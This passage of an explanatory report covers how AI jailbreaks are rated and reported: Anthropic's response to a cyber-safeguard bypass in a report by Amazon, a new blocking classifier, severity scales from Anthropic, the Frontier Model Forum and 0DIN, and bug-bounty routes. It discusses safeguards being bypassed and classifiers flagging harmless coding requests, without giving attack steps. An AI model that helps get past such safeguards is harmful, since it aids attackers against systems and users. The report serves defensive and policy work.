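Anthropic considered the bypass minor, although the government had responded as though it were serious. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only enabled routine defensive work, which the company was blocking to leave a safety margin.

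This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little new help, if Anthropic's tests were fair. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique could have unlocked. Techzine agreed that the bypass was minor, but acknowledged it knew very little about the specifics and relied on Anthropic's comparison with other models.

Anthropic trained a new classifier and says it blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that the rate could be lower for altered versions of the technique.

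Anthropic did not say how many more harmless coding and debugging requests the new classifier flagged, so outsiders can't weigh the extra false alarms against the added protection. If the bypass was as minor as Anthropic claims, the classifier gave programmers more false alarms while preventing little direct harm, though it may have helped get the controls lifted.

According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gives no results from those tests. FAR.AI's leaderboard supports the claim that the safeguards are generally strong but leaves out narrow bypasses like Amazon's, so it can't confirm that the repair works.

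### Anthropic's severity scale

The dispute was hard to settle partly because companies and governments had no common way to rate a jailbreak. In July Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts' work |
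| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

The sum of the four scores determines the level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

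Assessors can raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if there is no quick way to fix the problem, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with others.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find Log4Shell, the assessor first scores the attacker's capability gain. That score is 0 because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 even if the technique is public and works every time.

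Assuming no other tool could find the flaw, Anthropic rates the same discovery as more severe if it happened in December 2021, because the attacker gains much more from the same model behaviour.

The earlier date also shows why assessors may need to raise a score. A technique that found only Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth because it works on a single vulnerability, but that vulnerability affected a huge number of systems. Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software as a reason to raise the level.

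According to Anthropic, other models could do the same work as the bypassed Fable 5, which would suggest no capability gain and a rating of CJS-0. A government that doubted Anthropic's tests would dispute that score, so a common scale also needs a scorer both sides trust.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

By November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had released Version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari reports that the Forum will test it on different jailbreaks and accept comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

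The framework keeps Anthropic's four axes under slightly different names, but changes some of the scoring.

| | Anthropic's draft | Forum's Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Top score for capability gain | 4, for expert-level output or a large benefit to experts | 3, for abilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability gain of zero | The jailbreak is CJS-0 | Ordinary policies and security ratings should handle the problem |
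| Breadth | Rises with the number of targets and types of attack | Top score requires at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Final rating | Sum of the four axes, which assessors may raise | Sum of a severity score and a likelihood score, limited by capability gain |

The new top score for capability gain could be confusing. A jailbreak that removed every safeguard from a weak model would give an attacker all of that model's abilities, which suggests a score of 3. But the Forum emphasises gains over existing tools, so the jailbreak should probably score 0 if other tools were just as good.

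Both scales use a baseline that changes over time, so a score can become outdated. For example, helping someone flood a website with traffic may score zero because criminals already sell that service. The score could be higher if the model made the attack more effective than any service already on sale.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with three established systems for software vulnerabilities. CVSS rates severity, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC helps an organisation decide how to respond. A severe flaw that nobody can exploit may be less urgent than a moderate one that criminals already use. A single total can hide that difference, so a deployer should also look at the separate scores.

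Techzine mainly objects that Anthropic is trying to write rules for the whole industry. Anthropic replies that any scoring method will be imperfect but a shared one would still help, and says it is developing the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The move to the Forum gives other companies a formal role but doesn't make the process independent, because Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum and their own models are among those it would rate. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents "strikingly similar", though it could not confirm whether Anthropic helped to write the Forum's version.

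Neither scale would suit the study assistant, because both cover only cyberattacks and focus on what an attacker gains. If a jailbreak gets the assistant to encourage a pupil to harm himself, the attacker may gain no new capability, but the pupil could still be in serious danger. The company's own scale should reflect who could be hurt, how badly, and how many pupils have seen the answer.

The security group 0DIN uses a broader score for jailbreaks submitted to its bug bounty programme. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* gives the formula:

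score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V is the share of tested vendors affected, M is the share of models, R is the share of harmful subjects on which the technique works, and F is the quality of the harmful answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and produces answers with 80% fidelity. This jailbreak scores 6.95 out of 10.

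The score is useful for comparing techniques across the industry, but 40% of it depends on how many vendors and models are affected. A jailbreak that worked perfectly on every subject, but on only one model from one of the five vendors, would score 6.65. For a deployer using that model, it would be worse than the jailbreak in 0DIN's example.

### Bounties and reporting routes

Deployers can only fix weaknesses they know about, and outsiders often find them first. Bug bounties pay outsiders to report what they find. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic added a programme for cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. It also promised a team to monitor important reporting channels around the clock, and said it would begin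 temporary fixes as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

AI Frontiers argues that routes for reporting jailbreaks are still poor, and found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier model companies with a concrete one. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI and co-wrote the article, has personal contacts at many of these companies, but even his organisation has had mixed results. The article says companies listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. A shared severity scale might help with disputes over severity, but it would not set a deadline for repairs.

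A jailbreak can also affect several companies at once. Frontier Model Forum members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, according to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. The agreement is between member firms, so deployers outside the forum can't assume they will be warned.

The study assistant's company can at least make reporting easy by adding a button for pupils and teachers to report a bad answer, giving security researchers a contact address, and promising a first reply within two working days. A report should include the time and conversation identifier so that an engineer can find the exchange in the logs. If the attack also works on the underlying model without the company's instructions, the company should report it privately to the model provider, because publishing the details before a fix would help other attackers.
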